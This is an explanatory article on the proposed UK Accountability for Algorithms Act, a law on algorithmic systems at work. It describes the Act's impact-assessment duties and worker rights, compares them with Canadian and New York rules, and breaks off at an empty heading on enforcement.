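# The Institute for the Future of Work's proposed Accountability for Algorithms Act

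## What gap in the law was the Act meant to fill?

The Accountability for Algorithms Act is a proposed UK law on the use of algorithmic systems at work. The Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW), a British research charity, proposed it in October 2020, and a cross-party group of MPs and peers took it up a year later. An algorithmic system is software that makes or informs decisions about people, together with the human choices around it, so the term includes many systems that nobody would call AI. The Act would require organisations to assess a system's likely effects before using it, disclose their findings and act on them. Nobody has introduced it in Parliament as a bill.

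### IFOW and its Equality Task Force

The Nobel prize-winning economist Christopher Pissarides, the technologist Naomi Climer and the employment barrister Anna Thomas founded IFOW, and Thomas became its director. *Equality through transition* announced a task force to work out how discrimination law applied to machine learning, software that derives its rules from patterns in past data. Helen Mountfield QC, an equality lawyer and principal of Mansfield College, Oxford, chaired the task force. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which oversees equality law, had a representative on it.

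The Task Force worked from cases about fictional companies, which the Institute for the Future of Work based on research and real uses of algorithms. The Institute invented the cases because outsiders knew too little about how real systems reached their results, and because it wanted examples that experts could analyse publicly. The Task Force therefore identified the gap in the law through legal reasoning about plausible situations, not by counting failed claims.

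Its final report, the Institute for the Future of Work's *Mind the Gap*, came out at a good moment, on 26 October 2020. That summer, exams had been cancelled because of Covid-19, and Ofqual, England's exams regulator, had adjusted students' A-level grades using their school's past results in the same subject. Students protested outside the Department for Education, and the government abandoned the adjusted grades. Mountfield and Josh Simons, another Task Force member, used the episode to call for the new law in *We need an Accountability for Algorithms Act* (2020), published in Prospect magazine. In their view, the model reflected real gaps in attainment and was built on the assumption that they would continue, which took away a student's chance to beat the school's record. They did not consider this "bias" in the usual sense. They also found it almost impossible to follow how Ofqual and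 the government had built the model.

The exam dispute is a slightly awkward argument for the proposed Act. Ofqual is a public authority, and the Equality Act already required public authorities to have due regard to equality in their work. That duty to think ahead did not prevent the dispute. IFOW's legal case is about private employers, who had no equivalent duty.

### Seven choices

The Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW) argues that people shape an algorithm's results at every stage, so the person who switched it on is not the only one who could be held to account. Its executive briefing, *An Accountability for Algorithms Act*, lists seven choices through which bias, or inequality already present in the data, can skew a decision. *Understanding AI at work*, IFOW's toolkit for employers and workers, illustrates most of these choices with an imaginary clothing retailer called Brill.

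1. **The outcome.** Brill wants higher productivity. Software needs something it can measure, so managers have to decide what counts as a good performer.
2. **The data sources.** Brill uses its personnel records, customer ratings and step counts from wristbands. Later it adds a phone app that tracks workers' movements.
3. **The variables.** Home postcode turns out to correlate with past pay rises. The designers take it out.
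4. **The training data.** The system looks for patterns in Brill's own history of who got a pay rise, so it inherits whatever past managers thought.
5. **The model.** Designers pick a type of statistical model, and some types are much easier to explain than others.
6. **The optimisation criteria.** Brill's designers give sales revenue twice the weight of steps walked.
7. **The way the model is embedded in use.** Senior managers tell workers to report suspected problems to a human manager and otherwise to follow the system's recommendations at all times.

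Brill then compares results for men and women and finds that the system favours men for pay rises. The developer removes every variable that represents gender, but the system still favours men because they made more of the past sales and the data contained few high-selling women. The developer then reduces the weight given to sales, which narrows the gap but makes the system less accurate.

Nobody at Brill set out to favour men, but people made the decisions at each step, and different decisions would have changed who got the money. This is why the people who design and deploy these systems should have legal duties. Those duties are difficult to apply because the decisions may be spread across a software supplier, a personnel department and a line manager, none of whom sees the whole process.

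### What the law already required

Two bodies of law mattered in 2020. The first, the Equality Act 2010, prohibits direct discrimination, which means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic such as sex, race, age or disability. It also prohibits indirect discrimination, where an employer applies an apparently neutral practice to everyone but it puts one group at a particular disadvantage. An employer can defend such a practice by justifying it, and a tribunal then weighs the discriminatory effect against the employer's reasonable needs.

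Brill's weighting for sales may be indirect discrimination. A woman who missed a pay rise would have to show that the weighting disadvantaged women, but not why. Brill would then try to justify it, presumably by pointing to the accuracy lost without it. This works well enough in theory, but only Brill has run the comparison, and the woman may not know that a weighting exists.

The other relevant body of law was data protection law, chiefly the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the UK kept after Brexit. It requires organisations to process personal data fairly and transparently, and gives people a right to a copy of their data. Organisations must carry out a data protection impact assessment before high-risk processing. Extra safeguards cover significant decisions made by software alone, but they may not apply where a manager makes the final decision on the software's recommendation.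 Imafidon and colleagues suggested that one of the limits that needed testing might be that the GDPR's "right to an explanation" covers only solely automated decisions.

IFOW saw four problems with existing law. People can bring claims only after they have been harmed, and they lack the information to do so. Private employers have no general duty to look for discrimination in advance. No single regulator is responsible, because the Equality and Human Rights Commission oversees equality and the Information Commissioner's Office oversees personal data.

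The government had rejected much of this argument before IFOW made it. In March 2018 the Labour MP Liam Byrne proposed new clauses to the Data Protection Bill. One would have required employers to carry out an algorithmic impact assessment, a documented study of a system's likely effects on people. The transcript, Parallel Parliament's *Data Protection Bill [Lords] (Eighth sitting) Debate* (2018), shows Byrne crediting the Future of Work Commission, which Mountfield had co-chaired, and thanking her. Victoria Atkins, the Home Office minister, replied that the law was already adequate. She said an employer whose software rejected applicants with names suggesting a particular ethnicity would be liable for race discrimination, whether or not anyone intended it. Atkins also objected to adding "an entirely new regulatory structure" for computer-assisted decisions at work to existing employment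 and data protection law. She wanted employers to know that they were accountable for every decision in the same way. Byrne withdrew the clauses.

Atkins was right about liability, and IFOW's side sometimes overstated the gap. The parliamentary group that later backed the proposal, for example, wrote that companies did not have to produce any assessment of how algorithmic systems affected their workforce. But a data protection impact assessment must cover risks to people's rights and freedoms, which can include discrimination, and IFOW's own toolkit describes systems as high-risk if they use workers' personal data and could affect their access to work or working conditions. Many employers would therefore have had to carry out some kind of assessment. They did not have to publish it, though, and it covered the risks from processing personal data, so an employer could complete one without comparing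 outcomes for different social groups or examining how the system affected job quality.

The claim in IFOW's briefing that regulators lacked effective powers is also somewhat overstated. The Information Commissioner could already fine organisations and order them to stop processing data, but was not responsible for equality law.

The point about information holds up best. Byrne gave the committee the example of "Mr A", a 56-year-old web developer looking for work. Employers advertise suitable jobs online only to people aged 26 to 35, so he never sees the advertisements or learns that he was excluded. The Equality Act forbids this, but he has no reason to use it. When Byrne asked how many prosecutions there had been over targeted job advertising, Atkins had no figure to hand, according to Parallel Parliament's transcript, and offered to write to him. Another Labour MP, Daniel Zeichner, guessed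 that the number was low. A low number would fit Atkins's view that the law was working, but it would fit Byrne's view equally well, since people who do not know they have been wronged do not sue. Byrne conceded that both sides needed more facts.

Parliament has since loosened part of this baseline through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. In 2020, the GDPR let an organisation make a significant decision by software alone only if a contract made it necessary, the law authorised it or the person had explicitly consented. An employer can now rely on most of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data, provided it tells people about the decision, lets them make representations and contest it, and gives them access to human intervention. Stricter conditions remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health, ethnicity or trade union membership. The 2025 Act also treats a decision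 as solely automated when no human was meaningfully involved, which makes it harder to avoid the rules by having a manager click "approve".

The law still requires data protection impact assessments, but the new safeguards for automated decisions apply after a decision has been made. IFOW had wanted the law to move towards checks before anyone uses the system.

### Why a statute and not guidance

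The government had asked the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, its advisory body on data-driven technology, to look into bias in algorithmic decisions. The Centre's *Review into bias in algorithmic decision making* appeared on 27 November 2020, a month after *Mind the Gap*. Thomas was one of the review's three independent advisers, along with the computer scientist Reuben Binns and the barrister Robin Allen QC. She published her disagreement the same day.

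The Institute and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation largely agreed on the problem. The Centre wanted a "more rigorous and proactive approach" to finding and reducing bias. Its *Summary Slide Deck CDEI review into bias in algorithmic decision making* holds organisations and their leaders responsible for decisions, whether made by an algorithm or a team of people. The review recommended a mandatory transparency duty for the public sector but not for private companies, and otherwise relied on guidance and better coordination.

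In her reply, *Accountability for algorithms* (Ada Lovelace Institute, 2020), Thomas supported the review's findings but rejected its remedy. She thought the word "bias" had led the review to focus more on individual prejudice and less on inequalities that run through the data. She wrote that voluntary guidance and self-regulation had failed, and that statutory guidance would fail too. She argued that if early action was as important as the Centre believed, someone had to be required to take it.

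That last step is the strong one, because guidance can explain how to comply with the Equality Act but cannot add a duty that Parliament left out. If private employers have no general duty to test a hiring tool for discrimination before using it, a regulator can do little more than recommend testing. IFOW's briefing also argues that a dedicated statute is the clearest way to settle who is responsible for what.

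The claim that guidance had already failed is harder to assess. Thomas cited IFOW's case studies and a general failure to put principles into practice. But some of the relevant guidance was very new. The Information Commissioner's Office and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, had issued their joint advice on explaining AI decisions only that May. Thomas also argued that Britain would gain from regulating first, as she thought it had in medicine. That argument soon weakened, because the European Commission proposed its own AI regulation in April 2021.

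### From report to draft clauses

Three main texts set out the proposal. *Mind the Gap* and its executive briefing, both from October 2020, put equality at its centre. The second text came from the All-Party Parliamentary Group on the Future of Work, an informal cross-party group of MPs and peers that is not an official committee and has no power to legislate.

The APPG on the Future of Work opened an inquiry into AI and surveillance at work in May 2021, prompted by public concern and another IFOW report, *The Amazonian Era*, and took evidence until July. Its chairs were the Conservative MP David Davis, the Labour MP Clive Lewis and the Labour peer Jim Knight. The group's report, *The New Frontier* (2021), published that November, made the proposed Act its first recommendation. It also proposed widening the Act's assessments to cover all significant effects on work, using the Good Work Charter,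 IFOW's ten-part standard for job quality, as a checklist.

Much of the inquiry's evidence was testimony. James Bloodworth, a journalist who had worked undercover in low-paid jobs, said managers presented productivity targets as the speed other workers were reaching, and workers had no way to check. Abigail Gilbert, IFOW's head of research, described women cancelling care arrangements to respond to last-minute shifts. The Oxford law professor Jeremias Adams-Prassl said the technology had spread from warehouses to professional firms and universities. Mountfield testified that the existing legal framework was inadequate, and the group adopted her view.

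In polling by the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British unions, and the research firm BritainThinks, 31% of workers agreed that staff at their workplace were consulted before new technology was introduced. The question covered all new technology, so the result is only indirect evidence about algorithms. IFOW's own survey with the shopworkers' union Usdaw was more directly relevant. Of 974 respondents, 67% were "not at all confident" that they knew how their data fed into assessments or predictions of their performance. A survey run with one union cannot represent the whole workforce, but it is relevant to the information problem in a sector where these systems are common.

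The parliamentary group's endorsement was not independent, because IFOW was the inquiry's strategic research partner and helped to research and write the report. Of the ten expert witnesses whom the group thanked by name, Gilbert worked for IFOW, Anne-Marie Imafidon was one of its trustees and Mountfield had chaired the Task Force that invented the proposal. The ten also included outsiders, such as Tabitha Goldstaub, who chaired the government's AI Council and favoured making companies deal with adverse effects early. None of the ten represented a large employer accused of managing people this way. The report is good evidence that politicians from two parties were willing to endorse the idea, but weaker evidence that it had withstood hostile scrutiny.

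IFOW published the third text the same month, in an annex to a policy briefing on algorithmic impact assessments. It is a first draft of the Act's clauses and the closest the proposal has come to being a bill.

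## What would employers and developers have to do?

The proposed Act centres on a single duty to carry out an algorithmic impact assessment before buying or using a system at work, disclose the assessment and act on it. Acting on it is the most demanding part. Public authorities must already have "due regard" to equality, but they can meet that duty by considering the subject carefully and then carrying on as planned. The APPG on the Future of Work wanted to strengthen the equality duty to match the new one and extend it to private employers.

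### The four stages

The parliamentary group divided an assessment into four stages:

1. Identify the people and communities that the system might affect, particularly vulnerable groups. Workers always count. This list also determines whom the organisation consults later.
2. Analyse the risks and work out what could prevent them. The analysis covers everything in the Good Work Charter, such as autonomy and wellbeing, as well as discrimination.
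3. Take action, by changing the system's design or the arrangements for managing it, and be open about the choices made.
4. Keep assessing the system while it is in use, and respond to any problems.

The group thought the law should state the aim and basic requirements of an assessment but not how to meet them. A statutory code would list the factors to consider, and regulators and industry bodies would add guidance for each sector.

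The draft clauses call for an assessment that includes a technical audit, consultation, an account of possible adjustments, and an examination of the system's impacts on equality, human rights, safety, privacy and good work. The organisation would review the assessment every two years, or when the system's function or scope changed.

A technical audit alone would not be enough. The Institute for the Future of Work's *Artificial intelligence in hiring* examined tools for auditing recruitment software and found that they were often inadequate for ensuring compliance with UK equality law. An audit can measure how often software selects people from each group, but it cannot settle whether an employer has a good enough reason for the difference, or whether the software has made the job worse for the people who get it.

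### Reasonable steps, and whose they are

The draft clauses would require an employer that found a problem to take "reasonable steps" to address it. What is reasonable would depend on the organisation's size and resources, the severity of the harm and how close the organisation is to it. A national retailer would have to do more than a corner shop, and a risk of dismissal would require more effort than a risk of an inconvenient shift.

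British employers know this kind of test from the Equality Act, under which an employer can avoid liability for discrimination by its staff if it took all reasonable steps to prevent it. The test is flexible, but employers would not know exactly what the proposed Act required of them until tribunals or regulators had decided some cases.

The 2020 briefing was more ambitious. The Institute for the Future of Work wanted "reasonable adjustments" that would eliminate unlawful discrimination and also advance equality of opportunity and "fair outcomes". This could be a much larger obligation, because an employer can obey discrimination law and still produce outcomes that many people would call unfair. The briefing does not define fair outcomes, but it adds that strategic decisions should take account of socio-economic and "postcode" disadvantage, neither of which is a protected characteristic.

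The 2020 briefing would apply the duties to developers and other key actors in the supply chain as well as employers. The draft clauses include a duty to design systems for accountability. A developer would presumably have to keep records of its design choices and build the system so that someone else could test it.

The draft clauses also require organisations to secure their suppliers' cooperation by contract. This is sensible, because most employers rent their software and cannot inspect it. It would work best for large customers, though. A chain with 500 shops can refuse to sign until the supplier agrees to hand over test results, while a café using the same product would probably have to accept the standard terms. That is a good reason to put a duty on developers directly.

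### Which systems would count?

The texts differ on which systems the duties would cover. The 2020 briefing applies them only above a "risk-based contextual threshold". The APPG on the Future of Work kept the threshold and said the main test would be whether a system significantly affected work or workers, for instance by determining access to a job or its terms and conditions. But in its November 2021 policy briefing, IFOW doubted that a threshold was of much value at work, and its draft clauses cover any machine-learning system deployed there.

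A threshold for assessment is somewhat circular, because an employer has to know what a system does to people before it can say whether the effects are significant, and the purpose of the assessment is to find that out. American legislators faced a similar difficulty. At a 2022 event recorded in the Institute for the Future of Work's *International learnings on algorithmic impact assessments*, Brittany Smith of Data & Society, a US research institute, described two versions of a federal Algorithmic Accountability Act. The 2019 version covered "high risk" systems, while the 2022 version covered systems used in critical decisions, such as those about loans or healthcare. Smith preferred the later version because it is hard to judge a system's risk apart from the setting in which people use it.

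The Act would cover even spam filters and translation tools, because they use machine learning, and a full assessment of each one every two years would waste everybody's time. The reasonable-steps test would limit what an employer had to do about a harmless system, but the employer would still have to assess it.

The draft clauses are also narrower than the earlier texts in one respect. Many systems that manage people follow rules written by hand or fairly simple statistical formulas, as did Ofqual's grading model, which helped to launch the campaign for the Act. A workplace version of that model might not count as machine learning.

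### A hypothetical example

In this hypothetical example, a supermarket chain wants to buy a tool that ranks applicants for shop-floor jobs. The tool scores each applicant on an application form and a timed online game, and store managers interview those ranked near the top.

At the first stage, the chain lists the people the tool could affect. They include older and disabled applicants, who may be slower at the game, and store managers, who will lose some of their discretion. The chain asks staff and their union about the plan before it signs anything.

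At the second stage, the supplier runs the tool on 1,000 of last year's applications. It has agreed to do so because the chain made this a condition of the contract. The results by age are:

| | Applicants | Shortlisted | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 600 | 180 | 30% |
| 50 or over | 400 | 72 | 18% |

The older group's rate is 0.6 times the younger group's (18 divided by 30). The chain traces much of the gap to the game's time limit, and nobody can explain what the game has to do with serving customers.

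At the third stage, the supplier stops scoring speed and runs the test again. Of the same 252 shortlist places, 168 now go to the younger group and 84 to the older one, so the rates are 28% and 21% and the ratio rises to 0.75. The chain must now decide whether it would be reasonable to do more, such as dropping the game or having a manager read the borderline applications. The proposed Act does not require equal rates, so the chain might keep the tool as it is, but it would have to explain why. A large company could not easily argue that it lacked the money to look further.

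The fourth stage begins when real people apply. The chain compares the actual rates with the test results and reviews the assessment if the supplier changes what the tool does.

Existing law covers some of this. Using the first version of the tool might well be indirect discrimination, but a rejected applicant would have to suspect the game and then bring a claim. The chain could complete a data protection impact assessment without comparing shortlisting rates by age. Under the proposed Act, the chain would be at fault for not making that comparison, even if the tool later turned out to be fair.

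### Three models

IFOW reviewed three models for such assessments: a Canadian questionnaire, the data protection impact assessment, and a model designed for public agencies.

Since 2020, Canada's federal government has required its own departments to complete algorithmic impact assessments under a directive on automated decisions. Benoit Deshaies, whose team at the Treasury Board Secretariat looked after the directive, explained the method at the 2022 event. Officials answer about 80 questions, including how long a decision's effects last, how easily someone could reverse them and whether the people affected are vulnerable. The answers produce an impact level, which determines the department's obligations. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that a human must make the final decision at the two highest levels.

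This avoids much of the threshold problem, because the questionnaire is required for every system within the directive's scope, but heavy duties apply only to the riskier ones. The directive's wide scope also matters for hiring, since the rules apply even if the software only gives an officer a score or a recommendation, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. IFOW also seems to have borrowed from the directive. The version issued by the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (2021) requires departments to update an assessment when a system's functionality or scope changes, and the draft clauses include the same trigger.

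Private employers already have to carry out data protection impact assessments, but the focus on personal data makes these too narrow for IFOW's purposes.

The public agency model, which the AI Now Institute proposed in 2018, gives outsiders the largest role. An agency publishes its own assessment of a system before acquiring it, lets external researchers examine the system and invites public comments. This is harder to copy in a private company because it has trade secrets and does not answer to an electorate. The proposed Act would give part of the public's role to workers and unions.

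### Would it be more than paperwork?

An organisation that assesses its own system has a strong incentive to find it acceptable. It has usually already spent money on the system, and the managers who chose it may also be completing the assessment. Smith gave a similar warning at the 2022 event, saying that companies will choose the tests for their own products if nobody else decides how assessments should work.

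Canada's experience somewhat supports the worry. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) examines a completed Canadian assessment of a tool that assesses employee reviews. The assessment contained little discussion of why the tool might cause harm. It opened with yes/no questions, such as whether the stakes of the decision were very high, and left no room to elaborate. An official could answer them honestly without learning much about the tool.

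Deshaies was more positive. He said the process had made departments aware of harms they might have missed and had led to more accurate decisions, though he gave no figures and was describing his own programme. For the process to work, he said, departments had to start early and not treat the assessment as a checklist at the end. He also said it had to be mandatory, because otherwise deadlines and costs would get in the way.

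The directive has become stricter since then. In 2022 it covered only services to people outside government, and Deshaies wanted to extend it to decisions about government employees, perhaps with questions drawn from the Good Work Charter. Amendments in 2023 extended it to internal services and required departments to publish the assessment and peer review findings before launching a system. The assessments may also have improved. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reports that earlier ones were often left to IT departments, and that officials said adding lawyers and subject experts had made them better. But nearly half of the published assessments concern the immigration agency, so they provide little evidence about employment.

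New York City is a closer comparison, because its law applies to private employers. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The audit compares selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, so it would not have detected the supermarket's problem with age.

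Few employers seem to have published audits or notices. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023 and found 18 audits and 13 notices. The researchers could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule a human conclusion. Two employers can use identical software and only one will be covered, depending on how each describes its hiring process. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. This is the best argument for the draft clauses' lack of a threshold.

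The published audits also have problems. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected all 116 they could find up to November 2024. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. In 53% of the audits, at least one group's selection rate was below four-fifths of the comparison group's, which American regulators use as a rule of thumb for possible discrimination. The law does not require employers to act on such a result. Data on race or sex was missing for some applicants in 83% of the audits, and for most applicants in some of them. A few audits used artificial test data, including applicant scores from a random number generator.

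Enforcement was poor too. In a December 2025 audit, New York's State Comptroller called the responsible city department's enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department had reviewed 32 published audits and identified one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. The staff also made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, and 75% never reached the department. The department has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

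IFOW's proposal would require employers to act on what they found and would put duties on developers as well. New York mostly tried disclosure without either requirement, so its experience is not a direct test of the proposal. But it does give reason to doubt that a legal duty would produce good assessments by itself.

IFOW has also published voluntary guidance that takes employers through much the same process as the proposed Act. The *Good Work Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, issued in March 2023 with funding from the Information Commissioner's Office, starts with a check on whether a full assessment would be proportionate, which reintroduces a kind of threshold. Employers then work through the risks with their staff and set up a permanent workplace forum to monitor the system. The method depends on software suppliers disclosing enough information, and it does not specify how to choose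 a good technical auditor.

A version for union representatives followed in June 2024. IFOW invited organisations to discuss pilots and planned to test the method in a sandbox, a supervised trial with real users. IFOW's *The Accountability Challenge* describes work on a sandbox but gives no results. IFOW does not appear to have published any results from employers who tried the assessment either, so it is not yet clear whether the method changes what employers do.

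IFOW proposes two safeguards in response to the criticism that the assessments amount to self-certification. The parliamentary report says that every assessment must include "an element of independent evaluation". The 2020 briefing would let regulators obtain the full assessment, including its sources and methods, while the public would see only a summary.

The parliamentary report does not settle who would appoint the evaluator or what would happen if the employer disliked the findings. In New York, auditors must have no financial stake in the employer or the outcome, but the employer still chooses and hires them. Some auditors told researchers that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

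Access for regulators looks like the stronger safeguard, since an employer would know that someone might check its work. It would still depend on the regulator's skill. The city's officials and the Comptroller's staff reached different conclusions from the same 32 audits.

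## What could workers, unions and regulators do under it?

Workers would not normally see the full assessment. The draft clauses give them information in four steps instead:

1. The organisation publishes a statement of what the system is for.
2. It notifies people when a system bears on hiring, pay, work allocation, monitoring, discipline or dismissal.
3. It provides a summary of the assessment to people who ask.
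4. It gives a person a written explanation of how the system applies to them, if they request one within three months.

More sensitive material would go only to regulators and researchers.

Notice is probably most useful to people already in a job, since they cannot ask about a system they have never heard of. It would not have reached Mr A, the web developer in Byrne's example, because an employer cannot notify someone who never saw its advertisement. The public statement might have helped him, though it would more likely have helped a charity investigating job advertising.

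In its 2020 briefing, the Institute for the Future of Work wanted a right to know about the human decisions behind a system as well as the technical ones. At Brill, the imaginary retailer, the explanation would include the decision to give sales more weight than steps. The APPG on the Future of Work added that the explanation should make sense to a worker with no technical knowledge and set out how to seek redress. The group's proposals also covered partly automated decisions, so an employer could not avoid explaining a system by having a manager approve its recommendations.

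Suppose a warehouse disciplines a worker called Marta, who collects items from the shelves. Her target is 95 items an hour. She collects 675 in a shift of seven and a half hours. The warehouse's computer system records this as 90 an hour and recommends a warning, which her manager signs. But the conveyor belt had stopped for 45 minutes, which the system counted as working time. Excluding the stoppage, she collected 100 items an hour.

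Marta can already ask for a copy of her personal data, but it might show only the figure of 90. Under the proposed Act, her employer would have told her beforehand that the system could affect discipline. The summary might show whether anyone had considered stoppages, and her written explanation should then show that the clock kept running during them. The explanation's usefulness would depend largely on how specific it had to be, since "The system compares your rate with a target" would be true but wouldn't help her.

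### Involvement before the decision

British employers must already consult their staff in some situations, such as large-scale redundancies. Typically, the employer asks for views on a proposal and then decides what to do. The APPG on the Future of Work wanted workers to have a say earlier, when the employer is still considering whether to adopt an algorithmic system, and to help shape its design and use. All workers, including those without a union, would have this right if the system was likely to affect work significantly.

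Marta's colleagues could have pointed out that the conveyor belt often stops and asked whether a target based only on speed would lead to injuries. The Institute for the Future of Work argues that technical audits leave workers no room to influence such compromises. An auditor can report that a system measures speed accurately, but the warehouse's managers and workers should decide how much speed matters.

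The right is only to "reasonable" involvement, and neither the 2020 briefing nor the parliamentary report gives workers a veto. Workers may also have little influence over the design of software that their employer buys ready-made. Adams-Prassl, the Oxford law professor, told a committee of MPs and peers that employers, especially smaller ones, were often at the mercy of their suppliers. He added that management tools increasingly come inside ordinary office software, according to the transcript in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights at work* (2023). Involvement would then mostly concern the settings, the targets and what managers do with the results, which would still be worthwhile because Marta's problem could well be a setting.

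The draft clauses also weaken early involvement somewhat, because they give workers the summary assessment only after deployment. Marta's colleagues would be consulted during the assessment, but they might have to comment without having seen the system's risks in writing. By the time they could read the summary, the employer would have paid for the system and trained managers to use it. Sharing a draft during the consultation would fix this and bring the Act closer to the public agency model.

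The evidence that involving workers improves systems is encouraging but limited. The APPG on the Future of Work reported that 49% of Usdaw members surveyed by IFOW thought more consultation would lead to better design and more effective use. That is less than half, although one would expect union members to favour consultation. Thomas, IFOW's director, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that a survey of firms, carried out with Warwick Business School, found that informing and consulting workers was associated with better results from new technology, but did not establish causation. Well-run firms may be better both at consulting workers and at introducing technology.

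In later voluntary guidance, the Institute for the Future of Work is more specific about how to involve workers. It recommends a workplace forum that includes workers' representatives and the managers responsible for legal compliance, so that workers have somewhere to challenge a system after its launch.

The APPG on the Future of Work also proposed some rights that have less to do with algorithms. Employers would have to advertise all jobs as flexible and accept reasonable requests for flexible working unless they had a good business case for refusing. Workers would have the right to disconnect outside agreed hours and to get reasonable notice of shifts and cancellations. The group had heard that scheduling software made workers feel constantly on call. But managers can also cancel shifts at the last minute without such software, so these rights would fit at least as well in ordinary employment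 law. Putting them in the Act would also have given employers more reasons to oppose it.

### Rights for unions and charities

An algorithm usually makes predictions about a person by grouping them with others who share some data, so some harms are visible only when someone compares groups. Suppose 40 people in Marta's warehouse work in the aisles for heavy goods and 160 work elsewhere. Over six months, 12 of the 40 (30%) receive warnings, compared with 16 of the 160 (10%). Each of the 12 knows only that they missed a target, and may well blame themselves.

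Thomas used this reasoning before the Joint Committee on Human Rights, arguing that relying on individuals to complain afterwards was not enough. She also noted that the groups an algorithm finds may not match the characteristics that equality law protects. For example, working in a heavy-goods aisle is not a protected characteristic. If the people there were mostly men, or mostly older, the pattern could support a discrimination claim, but somebody would first have to find it.

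In 2020, the Institute for the Future of Work proposed a "group right to know" that would let unions, charities and other collectives make employers understand and explain how their use of data affected equality. The All-Party Parliamentary Group on the Future of Work instead wanted unions and charities to exercise the individual rights to explanation and involvement on behalf of members who gave permission. It also proposed a separate right, which the TUC had asked for, for unions to be consulted whenever an employer introduced a "high risk" AI tool.

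The 2020 version fits the argument better. If the harm shows only in group outcomes, an explanation of Marta's own warning will not reveal it, whoever asks. Her union would need figures for the whole warehouse. It might find them in the summary assessment, but only if the employer had thought to compare aisles. Acting for individual members does solve a different problem, people's fear of complaining. Sian McKinley, an employment barrister at the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that people may be reluctant to sue their current employer, and that claims were more likely to come from people already dismissed using evidence from monitoring. A union could ask questions earlier, but if it had to name the member, the employer would still know who had prompted them.

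Unions are also missing from many of the workplaces where the rights would matter most. The APPG on the Future of Work heard that the worst abuses were happening in workplaces that unions had been unable to enter. It therefore wanted the government to support union access to physical and digital workplaces, and to pay for the TUC to train workers in AI. The absence of unions is a reasonable argument for including charities as well, though a charity with no members in a warehouse would struggle to know where to look for abuses.

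A regulator could also compare outcomes across a workforce, even where there is no union, so the argument about groups does not by itself mean that unions should hold the rights. But a regulator would not know about the conveyor belt, and it could examine only a few of the many workplaces.

### Trade secrets and gaming

Software developers told the parliamentary inquiry that a duty to give full explanations could expose their intellectual property and let workers "game" the system by improving their scores without doing the job better. The APPG on the Future of Work replied that disclosure could come in layers, with workers getting a meaningful explanation and regulators able to ask for the sensitive material. It took this approach from joint guidance by the Information Commissioner's Office and the Turing Institute. IFOW would also let organisations redact some details.

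This deals with most of the worry about trade secrets, because Marta can contest her warning without seeing the source code. She needs to know what the system measured, what it compared her with and what it left out, and very little of that would help a rival software company. Redaction is riskier, because an employer that decides what to remove can remove the embarrassing part and call it confidential. A regulator with the full text could catch this, but only in cases it had time to check.

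The layers do much less to prevent gaming, because workers often need the same information to contest a score as they would to manipulate it. If Marta learns that the system counts items and ignores their weight, she can protest that this is unfair to people in the heavy-goods aisles, but she can also leave the heavy items for somebody else.

The risk that workers will game the system is a weak reason to withhold explanations from them, however, because they already do so without any legal right to an explanation. Lord Henley, a member of the Joint Committee on Human Rights, mentioned that people working from home had found ways to make an idle laptop look busy, and Adams-Prassl said they could buy gadgets that imitate the movement of a mouse. Those workers had guessed what was being measured, and it was a bad measure. Employers that want people to meet a target also generally have to tell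 them what it is.

The objection is stronger for systems that look for theft or fraud, because telling people exactly what triggers an alert could help them avoid detection. McKinley noted that the Information Commissioner's old employment code accepted covert monitoring in very exceptional circumstances, such as suspected theft in a changing room. The Act would need a similar exception, preferably a narrow one, since employers could describe a lot of ordinary monitoring as fraud prevention.

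Secrecy aside, an employer may be unable to explain its system fully because the supplier never told it how the system works, or because the model is too complicated for anyone to follow. Layered disclosure cannot help if the employer doesn't have the information to disclose. McKinley told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that developers should have to disclose what they trained a system on and how it reaches decisions.

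### From a new forum to an existing one

In 2020, the Institute for the Future of Work wanted a new "intersectional regulatory forum" to enforce the Act, because no existing regulator covered all of the Act's duties. By 2021, the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum was an obvious alternative. The Information Commissioner's Office, the Competition and Markets Authority and the communications regulator Ofcom were already working together through it. The Institute noted that in May 2021 the government had asked the forum to identify gaps in regulation. The APPG on the Future of Work proposed adding the Equality and Human Rights Commission and a planned single enforcement body for employment rights to the forum.

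Between them, the two texts would give the regulators powers to:

- obtain full assessments
- carry out joint investigations and bring test cases
- issue statutory guidance that applies across sectors
- create certification schemes
- run sandboxes to try out new systems or rules
- suspend a system or impose conditions on its use

The first three appeared in 2020, along with a power to suspend a system during an investigation. The parliamentary group added certification, sandboxes and the power to impose conditions. The power to impose conditions may be the most practical, because suspending the warehouse system could stop work for everyone, while requiring it to ignore conveyor stoppages would quickly fix Marta's problem.

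Using an existing forum avoids setting up another regulator, but Parliament would still have had to turn it into a different kind of body before it could suspend anything. The forum coordinated its members, and each kept its own powers. Parliament would also have had to decide who would be responsible if the members disagreed. The APPG on the Future of Work seems to have had some doubts too, because it suggested that the government might eventually need a specialist AI regulator.

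The forum's mix of roles could also create conflicts of interest. If it had certified a hiring tool, or helped to develop it in a sandbox, it might be slow to admit that the tool was harmful. The parliamentary report does not explain how the forum would keep these roles separate.

Neither text bans any use of algorithms outright. Adams-Prassl told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the law should forbid a few uses, such as predicting pregnancy in order to dismiss workers, or predicting union membership in order to reject applicants. IFOW's approach would leave such cases to assessment, existing discrimination and union law, and the regulators' power to suspend.

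### What happens when an employer breaks the rules?

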